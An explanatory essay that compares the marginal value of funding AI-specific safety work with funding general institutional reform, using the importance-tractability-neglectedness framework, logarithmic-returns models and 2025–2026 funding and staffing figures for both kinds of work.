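# The marginal value of AI-specific work compared with general institutional reform

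## What is being compared, and how is the value of one more dollar estimated?

Advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe if humans lose control of very capable systems, or if someone uses those systems to kill on a large scale. People who want to lower this risk can put money and time into work on AI itself, or into improving government and public debate in general, which will have to deal with AI along with everything else. To choose between the two, a donor needs to estimate marginal value, which is the good that one more dollar or worker adds, given what other people already spend. The average result of past spending is a poor guide to this because earlier donors and workers usually took the best opportunities.

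AI-specific work is work meant to reduce harm from advanced AI. Examples include alignment research, in which scientists try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, and model evaluation, in which testers check what a new system can do before its developer releases it. They might test, for instance, whether it can help someone break into a power company's network. General institutional reform is work to improve democracy, state capacity (a government's ability to decide well and carry out its decisions) or public reasoning across all issues. Examples include a campaign for ranked ballots and an effort to help an agency hire specialists faster.

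In this comparison, work counts as AI-specific or general based on its purpose, not on how much it helps with AI oversight. Faster hiring might improve AI oversight more than many AI policy papers do, but it is still general reform because it also helps the tax office and the food inspectors. A scheme that places machine-learning engineers in ministries is AI-specific, even though ministries are general institutions.

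### What "broad" means

Writers on this subject often call general reform "broad" and AI-specific work "narrow". Wiblin (2015) listed six possible meanings of these terms in *What is a 'broad intervention' and what is a 'narrow intervention'?*. The two that cause most of the confusion are the number of causal paths by which a project could do good and the number of steps along a path. In a reply, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used "broad" for many paths and "indirect" for a long one. Here, too, "broad" means many paths.

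Work is more likely to succeed when it has more paths to its goal, and less likely when each path has more steps. If a path has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the whole path works about 33% of the time. With three independent paths like this, the chance that at least one works is about 70%. General institutional reform tends to have many paths, each with many steps. For example, a better civil service could help with AI through regulation or through the handling of an emergency, but either path would take many steps to affect an AI system.

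Many plans also depend on a single step at one stage but have many paths to success at another. Wiblin's example is lobbying over education policy, which must change the law before it can do good in many ways. Similarly, if a voting reform depends on a ballot measure with a 20% chance of passing, its chance of success can't exceed 20%, however many good effects would follow. Having many paths also doesn't protect against being wrong about whether the goal is good. A plan may have many ways to improve humanity's forecasts, but if better forecasts turn out to be harmful, succeeding in any of those ways does harm.

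Cotton-Barratt replied that direct, narrow projects should normally meet a higher standard of proof, because the proof is easier to find. He considered indirect, narrow projects the most suspect, since they rely on a single long chain and a mistake about any link can make the whole project fail.

### The three factors

The usual method for comparing unlike problems scores each on importance, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed it around 2013, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *ITN framework*. In May of that year, GiveWell (2013) announced in *Refining the goals of GiveWell Labs* that it was shifting from judging single charities to judging whole causes. For each cause, it would ask what the problem was, what anyone could do about it, and who else was working on it. It would look for causes with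 little philanthropic money relative to their importance and tractability, partly because its staff had found that they could hardly judge a project without knowing who else funded work in the area.

A year later Karnofsky (2014), in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, applied the idea to politics and named the three qualities importance, tractability and crowdedness. Importance was the benefit of a small, medium or large policy "victory", tractability was the prospect of winning one, and crowdedness was how much advocates already pushed for similar goals. The subjects under investigation included the general functioning of democratic processes, so people have used the method on institutional reform almost from the start. Karnofsky acknowledged that the judgements were coarse. He graded importance on about three levels, and a field could be crowded in one respect but not in another, for instance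 with plenty of academic research and hardly any think-tank work.

The quantitative version came from separate work on valuing research whose difficulty nobody knows. Cotton-Barratt's *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, from December 2014, gives that value as *kB/z*, where *B* is the benefit of having a solution a year sooner, *z* is total spending so far and *k* reflects how hard the problem looks. Cotton-Barratt noticed that these terms corresponded to importance, neglectedness and tractability, without having set out to reproduce the informal model. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, then built the definitions into a scoring system, set out in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*.

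In this version, marginal value is importance × tractability × neglectedness. Let *V* be the value of fully solving the problem, *R* the resources now spent on it, and *f(R)* the fraction of the problem that *R* resources solve. The derivative *f′(R)* is the further fraction that one more dollar solves.

| Factor | Units | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance | good done ÷ fraction of the problem solved | *V* |
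| Tractability | fraction of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources | *R f′(R)* |
| Neglectedness | proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar | 1/*R* |
| Marginal value (the product) | good done ÷ extra dollar | *V f′(R)* |

"Fraction of the problem solved" and "proportional increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. In symbols, *V* × [*R f′(R)*] × [1/*R*] = *V f′(R)*. For a problem that people either solve or don't, *f* is the probability of success, and 80,000 Hours treats a 10% chance of solving the whole problem as equal to a certain 10% reduction in it.

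Cancer, for example, kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets roughly 100 times as much research money, over $80 billion a year against $800 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*. If deaths measure importance and the two fields are equally tractable, a further dollar for tuberculosis research does 100 ÷ 8, or about twelve, times as much good as one for cancer research. Equal tractability is the weaker assumption. Coefficient Giving, a large funder that grew out of GiveWell's cause research, now gives significantly more weight to importance than it once did, and somewhat less to tractability because its staff found it hard to predict a few years ahead.

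### Why returns might be logarithmic

The result depends on the shape of *f*. The common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of resources solves about the same additional fraction of the problem. Cotton-Barratt (2014) derived this in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* solely from ignorance about how difficult a problem is.

The derivation starts from a simplified problem with a fixed difficulty *D*, where spending less than *D* achieves nothing and spending *D* solves the problem completely. Nobody knows *D*, even to the nearest power of ten. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for this kind of ignorance is that no range from *X* to 10*X* should hold more than 30% of the probability. For someone that unsure, the probability distribution for *D* is a wide, fairly smooth hump on a logarithmic scale (where each step multiplies the cost by ten), and it is approximately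 flat across the middle. Where it is flat, *D* is as likely to lie between $10 million and $20 million as between $10 billion and $20 billion, so the next doubling of spending has the same chance of reaching *D* wherever spending stands now.

If *x* is the lowest plausible cost and *y* the highest, the chance of success by the time spending reaches *z* is

ln(*z*/*x*) ÷ ln(*y*/*x*)

and one more dollar adds the derivative of this, 1 ÷ [*z* ln(*y*/*x*)]. The *z* underneath is the whole case for neglectedness: twenty times the spending, one twentieth of the gain per dollar.

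The following numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for AI-specific work or institutional reform. If the cost of a solution is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from $1 million to $1 trillion, the range covers six orders of magnitude and ln(*y*/*x*) is about 13.8. Each doubling of spending within that range then adds 0.693 ÷ 13.8, or about 5 percentage points, to the chance of success.

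| Already committed | $10 million as a proportional increase | Added chance, judged before any work began | Added chance, given no success so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 billion | 0.5% | 0.036 points | 0.080 points |
| $40 billion | 0.025% | 0.0018 points | 0.0078 points |

In the third column the gap is twentyfold, and all of it comes from neglectedness. Tractability is the same in both rows, at about 0.072 points for each 1% of extra resources. (The doubling test that 80,000 Hours uses would put it at 5 points per doubling. The two measures differ by a constant factor when returns are logarithmic, so either will do for a comparison, provided it is the same one on both sides.)

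The last column matters because a donor today usually knows that the problem is still unsolved. If people would recognise a solution and haven't seen one, *D* must be larger than what they have spent, so all the probability lies in the rest of the range. The chance per dollar rises to 1 ÷ [*z* ln(*y*/*z*)]. It rises more for the $40 billion problem, which has less room left below the assumed ceiling of $1 trillion, and the gap shrinks from twentyfold to about tenfold. That is partly an artefact of the ceiling. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. The chance per dollar is then *α*/*z*, where the constant *α* describes the thickness of the tail. If *α* is the same in both rows, the gap returns to twentyfold. So a modelling choice that hardly anyone has evidence about can halve the smaller field's advantage, but doesn't reverse it.

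The assumption of logarithmic returns fails when people know something about what a problem costs to solve. A commenter on Kwa (2022), *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, gives the example of a COVID-19 vaccine, which was entirely neglected when the disease appeared. Going from $1 million to $2 million was never going to solve the problem, because nobody could supply billions of people for that amount, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion plausibly would. The commenter calls logarithmic returns an "ignorance prior", to be abandoned once the structure of a problem becomes clear. Some political reforms look more like the vaccine than like an open research question, because a national campaign below a certain size reaches few voters.

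AI safety and government reform, though, are each fields of many problems rather than single problems with a single threshold. Cotton-Barratt makes a separate argument for fields, and gives lobbying for a range of related policy changes as one example. It assumes that the difficulties of the problems are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and that no single success dwarfs the rest. Each order of magnitude then contains about as many problems as the one before and yields about the same total benefit, but costs ten times as much. If people solve the easiest problems first, actual returns, not only expected returns, are roughly logarithmic.

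The order in which problems are tackled makes less difference than one might think. In a spreadsheet model, Cotton-Barratt took 100 problems of equal benefit, each 5% harder than the last, and split resources equally among those still unsolved. With logarithmic returns, a unit of work would be one fifth as productive after 1,000 units as after 200, but in the model it was about one quarter as productive. The fit got worse towards the end of the field. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, productivity fell by a factor of only 1.4 instead of the predicted 2, because few problems were left and each got a larger share of the effort. The logarithmic rule is also unreliable at the very beginning of a field, which limits its use for young fields.

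Evidence from drug research also suggests that returns fall as the easy discoveries are used up. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, then rose modestly, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*. Stricter approval rules could have caused some of the decline, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of using up the easy discoveries. Returns to political reform may also behave differently from returns to laboratory research.

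If returns are logarithmic, tractability should vary less between problems than importance or neglectedness does. Kwa's baseline is a problem that one doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%, and few solvable problems are that hard. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved by a single doubling. The tractability of most problems therefore falls within a hundredfold range, while the scales that 80,000 Hours uses span a millionfold for neglectedness and a hundred-millionfold for importance. Kwa makes exceptions for problems that may have no solution even in theory and for problems that nobody knows how to approach. An optimist about institutional reform has to claim either that its returns aren't logarithmic or that it is important enough to make up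 for the resources it already receives.

### What the formula leaves open

The three-factor formula is true by definition. For any smooth curve *f*, multiplying by *R* and then dividing by *R* changes nothing, which leaves the value of a solution times the fraction of the problem that the next dollar solves. People who reject a conclusion reached with the formula must be disputing the estimates that went into it, or the assumption that returns diminish.

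Any argument that a field offers high returns because it is small depends on that assumption. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) point out that a high value of 1/*R* favours more work only if returns diminish. Suppose returns are linear, as when people pay to have a heap of rubbish carted away and each load costs the same. Then *f′(R)* is constant, so tractability, *R f′(R)*, grows in proportion to *R* and exactly cancels the fall in neglectedness. MacAskill and colleagues suggest replacing neglectedness with "leverage", which compares progress at the present margin with average progress over the whole job. When returns are linear, leverage stays at 1 however little money the field has, whereas 1/*R* would still make a small field look attractive. Other objections to using neglectedness as a guide, such as the chance that a field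 is small because nobody can make progress in it, also concern the shape of *f*.

*V* is also open to dispute. Bad institutions are often a risk factor, a condition that raises the chance of catastrophe but is not itself a catastrophe, so the value of fixing them depends partly on how much that would reduce AI risk.

Even *R* is harder to measure than it looks, because in the derivation from ignorance *z* is everything anyone has ever spent on the problem, whereas most published figures give annual spending. Cotton-Barratt shows that annual spending can be used instead of the total if funding has grown at a steady rate. The worked example is nuclear fusion, with $5 billion of annual spending, a benefit of $1 trillion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold, which gives about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar. But the calculation values an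 extra dollar by how much sooner it brings a solution. Unlike a fusion reactor, which is still worth having ten years late, a method for controlling AI is useless if it arrives after the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, so for AI the chance of success by a particular date matters more than this version of the formula allows.

The estimate also depends on whose spending is counted. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, by people who are consciously working on the problem, and accounts for indirect effort by lowering its estimate of tractability. Its example is ageing, where most progress probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. Both AI-specific work and institutional reform benefit from indirect effort. AI companies make their products more reliable for commercial reasons, and civil servants fix broken procedures without calling it reform. Leaving this work out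 distorts the comparison unless the tractability estimates account for it.

The boundary around the problem must also be the same for *V* and *R*. A well-chosen narrow problem nearly always scores better than a wide one. For example, "combating malaria" beats "global health" because malaria is an unusually promising part of global health. Comparing AI-specific work with all of democracy and government sets a fairly narrow problem against a very wide one. A donor who picked one promising, poorly funded part of institutional reform, and measured the value and funding of that part alone, could get a very different answer.

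## How much money and labour does each kind of work have now?

Donors expect to commit about $1.85 billion to AI-specific work in 2026, more than three times what they gave in 2025. Governments add roughly $100 million, and AI companies add an amount outsiders can only guess at. General institutional reform has no comparable total. Depending on which activities count as reform, it gets from a tiny fraction of what AI-specific work gets to about fifty times as much.

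### Donations for AI-specific work

In 2014 nearly all work on AI safety took place at two organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. They spent $1.75 million between them, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). In 2016 more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes, and together they spent about $6.6 million. The forecast for 2017, a very loose guess, was $10.5 million.

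The main donors today appear in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list that the crowdfunding platform last updated on 1 November.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | The funder's own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Guess, from $130m of grants in preparation |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target on a hiring page since taken down |
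| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Target; over $60m raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Forecast for a round with no published results |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | $15m | $40m | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Estimate |
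| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Projection from grants to 1 November |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | $10m | €50m spread over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Projection from grants to 1 November |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Money left by its predecessor |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m | |

Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the 2026 total, so its entry matters most, and it is fairly well supported. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Manifund reached its higher figure for 2025 by adding up two public grant lists, including an $85 million list for global catastrophic risks in general.

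Part of the billion dollars in 2026 commitments will pay for work in later years, though. Coefficient Giving's recent grants, for example, include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress.

The figure for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the least certain of the large entries. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The programme covers engineered pandemics, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models. By November the foundation still hadn't published a list of recipients.

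Some of the other money in the table isn't for AI. Macroscopic also gives to animal welfare and to "reason & democracy", the second of which would count here as general reform. Manifund's table includes all of SFF's money, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies 86% of it as going to AI.

Double counting is probably a smaller problem. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, for instance, and AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund. Even if every dollar that BlueDot and Manifund give away came from another funder in the table, the 2026 total would fall by $19 million, or 1%. The overlap through Longview could be larger, since it mostly advises other donors on where to give.

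The guesses affect the total more. The 2026 total would drop to about $1.47 billion, still 2.6 times the 2025 figure, if the OpenAI Foundation gives only the $130 million in preparation, Longview and Macroscopic give what they gave in 2025, Astralis stops at $60 million, and AISTOF gives the $25 million estimated in another Manifund database. Within the year, the expected figure for Longview has already fallen from $350 million to $200 million, and SFF's has risen from $30 million to $64 million.

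### Governments and AI companies

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models before their release, has £66 million a year (nearly $90 million) and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 HM Treasury promised it another £120 million but did not say over how many years (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over three years, that would raise the institute's budget by about 60%. The same package includes £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, £60 million for cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The package's AI-specific funding ranges from £120 million if only the institute counts to £415 million if all four items do.

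The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. Members of Congress wrote in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) that it had received $10 million of the $1.85 billion for its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's own slides, *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), list $11 million and a plan to reach $28 million in fiscal 2027. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year to do the tasks the government has already given it.

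Public and private money sometimes go into the same fund. The Alignment Project, a research fund run by the British institute, has over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences also back it. Adding up government, company and charitable spending would count some of this money twice.

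The largest gap in the AI-specific total is the companies' spending on their own safety teams. Around 2023 the teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the much smaller Conjecture probably cost about $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). That estimate is team size multiplied by salary, then doubled for overheads. In 2025 about 110 people worked on safety or governance at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and at $600,000 each they would cost $66 million. This is probably too low, because experiments on large models need expensive computing and many engineers do some safety work without belonging to a safety team. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) also made a rough count of safety staff and found very few compared with the people making the systems more powerful.

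### People

About 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, 300 of them on technical research and 100 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. By September 2025 there were about 1,100, of whom 600 did technical research.

These figures cover staff at organisations known for AI safety and are estimated mostly from the organisations' websites. The 2025 list has some errors. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. The AI Security Institute is listed with 50 technical staff, but its parent department, DSIT, reports over 100. The list also leaves out academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and this probably outweighs the overcounting.

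Part of the apparent growth in the AI safety workforce since 2022 comes from a better search for people already in the field. The newer data include more than 100 technical researchers for 2016, while the 2022 version had fewer than 50. A curve fitted to the newer data shows technical staff growing by 21% a year, far slower than the recent growth in money. More people may soon join the field. AI safety research fellowships are expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the whole 2025 workforce, though many of them won't find jobs in the field.

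General reform has no obvious headcount. A civil servant who fixes a hiring rule usually does it as part of another job.

### Money for general reform

Government modernisation has the largest budgets, and they are the hardest to interpret. In Britain, DSIT obtained an extra £117.2 million for the Government Digital Service in 2026–27 to expand the digital systems that departments share. This increase is almost twice the AI Security Institute's annual budget. The Government Accountability Office usually estimates that American federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on information technology. About four fifths of that keeps existing systems running, which hardly counts as reform, and much of the rest buys new equipment to carry out the same procedures.

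Aid for democracy abroad has shrunk and become less certain. The American foreign aid budget for fiscal 2023 set aside at least $2.9 billion for democracy programmes. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the cancellation of 83% of the programmes at USAID, the country's main aid agency. The size of the cut to democracy aid can't be calculated from these two figures, because the cancellations didn't fall evenly and other agencies spend part of the $2.9 billion.

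Donations for democracy at home are difficult to total, since voter registration, local news, civic education and lawsuits over election rules may or may not count. If only donations are counted, though, general reform is very unlikely to receive twenty times as much money as AI-specific work. That would take $37 billion a year, about a third of the roughly $110 billion that American foundations gave to all causes in 2024, including hospitals and universities.

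Budgets for forecasting and public reasoning are small enough that AI safety donors can make a difference to them. For example, the funders in Lightcone Commons decided to grant $275,000 to Manifold Markets, a site where people bet on future events. The grant is listed in the AI safety table, but a general forecasting site counts as institutional reform when work is classified by purpose.

### How the ratio depends on the boundary

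If the two kinds of work are equally tractable and have logarithmic returns, and general reform has N times the budget of AI-specific work, then fully successful general reform would have to be N times as valuable for its next dollar to do as much good. The table below gives this ratio for several ways of drawing the boundary between them. The budget in the final row is invented.

| What counts as general reform | Its money | What counts as AI-specific | Its money | General ÷ AI-specific |
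| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All US federal information technology | over $100bn | Donors in 2026 plus the UK and US institutes | $1.95bn | over 51 |
| The fifth that doesn't maintain old systems | about $20bn | The same | $1.95bn | about 10 |
| US democracy aid before the cuts | $2.9bn | Donors in 2025 | $0.57bn | 5 |
| US democracy aid before the cuts | $2.9bn | Donors in 2026 | $1.85bn | 1.6 |
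| New money for UK government digital services | £117m | UK AI Security Institute | £66m | 1.8 |
| One campaign for faster government hiring | $10m | Donors in 2026 | $1.85bn | 0.005 |

The top row overstates how crowded general reform is, because it includes the cost of every laptop and payroll system in the federal government. A donor who uses it would also have to count everything those systems do for the public when estimating importance. The bottom row understates crowding, because it compares a single reform with the whole field of AI-specific work. That work also includes very small fields that are less crowded than a $10 million hiring campaign. For example, the Corrigibility Research Fund, which pays for research on AI systems that let people correct them, plans to award at least $200,000 in 2026. In its first round, it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants.

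The middle rows are closer to the choice that most donors face, and the gap there is about twofold to tenfold. Disagreements about importance and tractability matter much more with a gap of that size than with a fiftyfold gap.

### What the recent growth does to the next dollar

Manifund's figures imply that annual donations for AI-specific work rose 3.3-fold in a year. If returns are logarithmic and nothing else changed, an extra dollar in 2026 does about 31% as much good as one did in 2025.

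This may overstate the fall, because funding hasn't grown steadily enough for annual figures to stand in for the total spent so far. Manifund also runs Trace, a database of grants. Its launch post, *Announcing Trace*, counted $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003, some of it estimated. By November 2026 the total was $3.5 billion. If that includes all the money expected in 2026, earlier funding came to about $1.65 billion and the total will slightly more than double during the year. If it includes only half of the money expected in 2026, the total will grow by about 70%. On this measure, the next dollar is worth between 47% and 58% of what it was before.

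The fall in marginal value looks smaller still for someone deciding where to work. If the workforce grows by 21% in a year, one more worker adds about 83% as much as before. This treats labour as the only input, but in practice each worker also adds more when more money is available. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, estimated that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Some readers doubted that staff were the real limit, and one named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The reply was that some of these organisations wanted a wider range of donors, that some extra spending would not meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and that its staff had no time to reassess every recipient.

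If returns are logarithmic, rising salaries and computing costs don't soften the fall in the value of an extra dollar. When everything costs twice as much, the field's budget buys half as much work, which makes the next unit of work twice as valuable. But the next dollar also buys half as much work, so the two effects cancel.

An increase in the problem's importance could offset the fall in marginal value. Coefficient Giving says one reason for its growth is that many experts now think AI systems able to transform society may arrive within a few years. The value of solving the problem would have to rise 3.3-fold to fully offset a 3.3-fold rise in annual funding. A donor who previously saw a 10% chance of such systems arriving while today's work still matters would have to raise that estimate to 33%. A donor who already thought this likely has less room to raise the estimate, so it should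 offset less of the fall.

Dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, according to the same recruitment post. Coefficient Giving argues that this makes early money more valuable, because organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums. With so much money expected, a donor who has nothing urgent to fund now may also find the field much more crowded later, whether or not the field can use the new money well.

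Funding cuts have made some general fields less crowded. If a democracy programme's funding halves and its supporters could restore the lost work at the old cost, logarithmic returns make the next dollar worth twice as much. Together with a doubling or tripling of AI-specific funding, that would make the next dollar for the democracy programme worth four to six times more than before, relative to a dollar for AI-specific work.

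The figures behind these calculations differ a good deal in quality.

| Figure | Amount | Source | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety spending, 2016 | $6.6m | *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* | Fair; company spending is a rough guess |
| AI safety donations, 2025 | $566m | Sum of Manifund's entries | Fair; two funders have no figure |
| AI safety donations, 2026 | $1.85bn | Sum of Manifund's entries | Moderate; $1.47bn on stricter assumptions |
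| Coefficient Giving's commitments, 2025 | $351m | Coefficient Giving | Good, but includes grants for several years |
| All recorded AI safety funding to November 2026 | $3.5bn | Manifund | Moderate; partly estimates |
| UK AI Security Institute, per year | £66m | AI Security Institute | Good; excludes the new £120m |
| US CAISI, 2026 | $10m–$15m | *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, NIST, IFP | Good on scale; sources differ |
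| Safety staff at four AI companies, 2025 | $66m | Headcount times assumed cost | Poor; probably too low |
| Full-time AI safety workers, 2025 | 1,100 | Count of staff at known organisations | Moderate; probably too low |
| Increase for UK Government Digital Service, 2026–27 | £117.2m | DSIT | Good, but covers only the increase |
| US federal information technology, per year | over $100bn | Government Accountability Office | Good on scale; mostly not reform |
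| US democracy aid, fiscal 2023 | $2.9bn | Congressional appropriation | Out of date since the 2025 cuts |
| Donations for general reform | well below $37bn | Comparison with all US foundation giving | A rough ceiling, not an estimate |

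## What is the strongest case for each?

### AI-specific work is small for its importance

The best-known argument for AI-specific work comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks. These are risks of human extinction, or of another irreversible outcome about as bad. Ord compares work targeted at particular risks with broad work, such as promoting peace. According to the EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, he points out that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more funding. Targeted work is so much more neglected that even people who disagree about which kind is better should favour it.

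*A critique of The Precipice* (Weiler et al., 2022) explains that Ord wants each donor to bring the world's actual spending closer to the ideal split between targeted and broad work. Suppose one donor thinks 30% of the money should go to targeted work and another thinks 1% is enough. If broad work has 20,000 times as much money, targeted work has about 0.005% of the total. Both donors should then give to targeted work, and they won't disagree about where the next dollar should go until targeted work's share has grown 200-fold, to 1%.

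The ratio for AI can't still be 20,000 to one, because 20,000 times the donations expected for 2026 would be $37 trillion, nearly a third of what the world produces in a year. In 2016, 20,000 times AI safety spending was only $132 billion, much less than governments spend on schools. Ord's comparison also covered far more than institutional reform. If general reform is defined as something closer to what a donor might fund, it gets roughly two to ten times as much money as AI-specific work, which then has 9% to 33% of the combined total.

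At those levels the two donors no longer agree. If they keep the same percentages for this narrower comparison, the one who wanted 1% for targeted work should now give to general reform. The one who wanted 30% should still give to AI-specific work if the gap is tenfold, but not if it is twofold. Ord's conclusion was robust because the funding gap was much larger than most people's disagreements about importance, which isn't true of a tenfold gap.

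Ord also needs a way to choose the ideal division without knowing which problems are easier to solve. In the book, he proposes funding each risk in proportion to its share of the total risk. Weiler and colleagues traced this rule to an article by Owen Cotton-Barratt, where they found it only as a conjecture. But it follows from logarithmic returns. If two problems are equally tractable, the next dollar spent on each does good in proportion to *V*/*R*, the problem's importance divided by its present resources. Moving money from the problem with the lower ratio to the one with the higher ratio helps until the ratios are equal, which happens when resources are proportional to importance.

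Weiler and colleagues' other objection is harder to answer. They suggest that what is already known should lower the expected tractability of AI work. Scientists understand biological risks fairly well, and most of the remaining obstacles are matters of engineering and policy, whereas nobody has a precise account of how an AI catastrophe would unfold. But uncertainty alone doesn't lower expected tractability. Someone who has no idea how hard alignment is should allow for the chance that it is easy as well as the chance that it is hopeless.

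The other half of the case is importance, which doesn't have to rest on the distant future. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the economist Charles Jones, starts from the value that American policymakers already put on a life, around $10 million. This makes avoiding a 1% chance of death worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, reducing it could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

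In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, the best policy is to spend at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing. For the United States that would be about $300 billion, more than 150 times what donors and the British and American institutes together expect to spend in 2026. This is strong evidence that the world spends too little on the problem, but weaker evidence about how to spend the money. A government could spend much of the $300 billion on AI research, or spend some of it on hiring and emergency planning, which would count as general reform.

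### Popular reforms already have funders

A reform that helps with everything has many potential supporters, which is a reason to expect less from one more dollar. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) make this argument in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* while asking how many different things a longtermist should fund. Longtermism is the view that the most important feature of present actions is their effect on the far future. They consider several indirect ways to lower the risk from new technologies. Better education could produce voters who demand better policy, better forecasting could give earlier warning of danger, and better decision-making in powerful institutions could lead to a stronger response.

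All of these have large co-benefits soon after they succeed. Partly for that reason, governments and foundations already give many of them a lot of attention, and most donors will find it hard to make further progress. Greaves and Tarsney think it might be so hard that the next dollar does less good than one spent on malaria nets, even after counting the reduction in technological risk.

A popular reform may not be fully funded. If a government funds one until its ordinary benefits no longer cover its cost, the next dollar buys only ordinary value for money plus whatever the reform does for AI, which the government probably didn't count. But governments also pass over reforms that would benefit nearly everyone. Legislators who won under one voting system, for example, have an obvious reason not to replace it, however large the co-benefits.

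Greaves and Tarsney give two exceptions. Long-term forecasting is quite neglected, and many health systems in poorer countries are badly short of money. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie studied the problem in 2017, more than half of the world's countries fell below the minimum standard in the International Health Regulations. Bringing them all up to standard would help to detect a pandemic wherever it started. On most of the risk estimates in the 2017 study, this would save more lives per dollar than malaria nets, even if the only benefit counted were a lower risk of human extinction. Greaves and Tarsney find this convincing, and they think there is a highly plausible case for giving at least some broad goals more priority. So they argue against assuming that a reform is underfunded because it is valuable, but accept that some reforms are underfunded.

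They are more doubtful about attempts to improve moral values or political institutions permanently. Enormous numbers of talented people have worked on this for thousands of years, in hundreds of competing directions. Extinction is permanent by its nature, but nothing obvious would keep a good constitution in place for a million years. Any estimate of the benefits also has to rely on subjective probabilities. (So does any estimate that the benefits are small, as they acknowledge.)

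The worry about permanence matters much less to a donor who is trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. A faster hiring system only has to last until the government needs the people it hires. Ord similarly argues in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that an action to prevent extinction can target an event in the near future, yet its value grows with the size of humanity's whole future. An institution's help in preventing such an event would be just as valuable if the institution fell apart a year later. Some changes might also last. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that this century might lock in values, institutions and the distribution of resources, perhaps indefinitely.

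Crowding is still a problem for this donor, and it is harder to measure when funders work against each other. If one group spends $50 million to introduce a voting system and another spends $50 million to stop it, the field has $100 million of funding but may have made no progress.

Alene, an animal welfare advocate, objected to democracy work in a 2026 forum post because it seemed that half of American society was already trying to save democracy while hardly anyone was trying to help farmed animals. A commenter replied that when a field is full of money, a newcomer can do a lot by improving how other people spend it. Giving Green, which advises donors on climate charities, has directed $56 million in this way, and Power for Democracies is trying to do the same for democracy.

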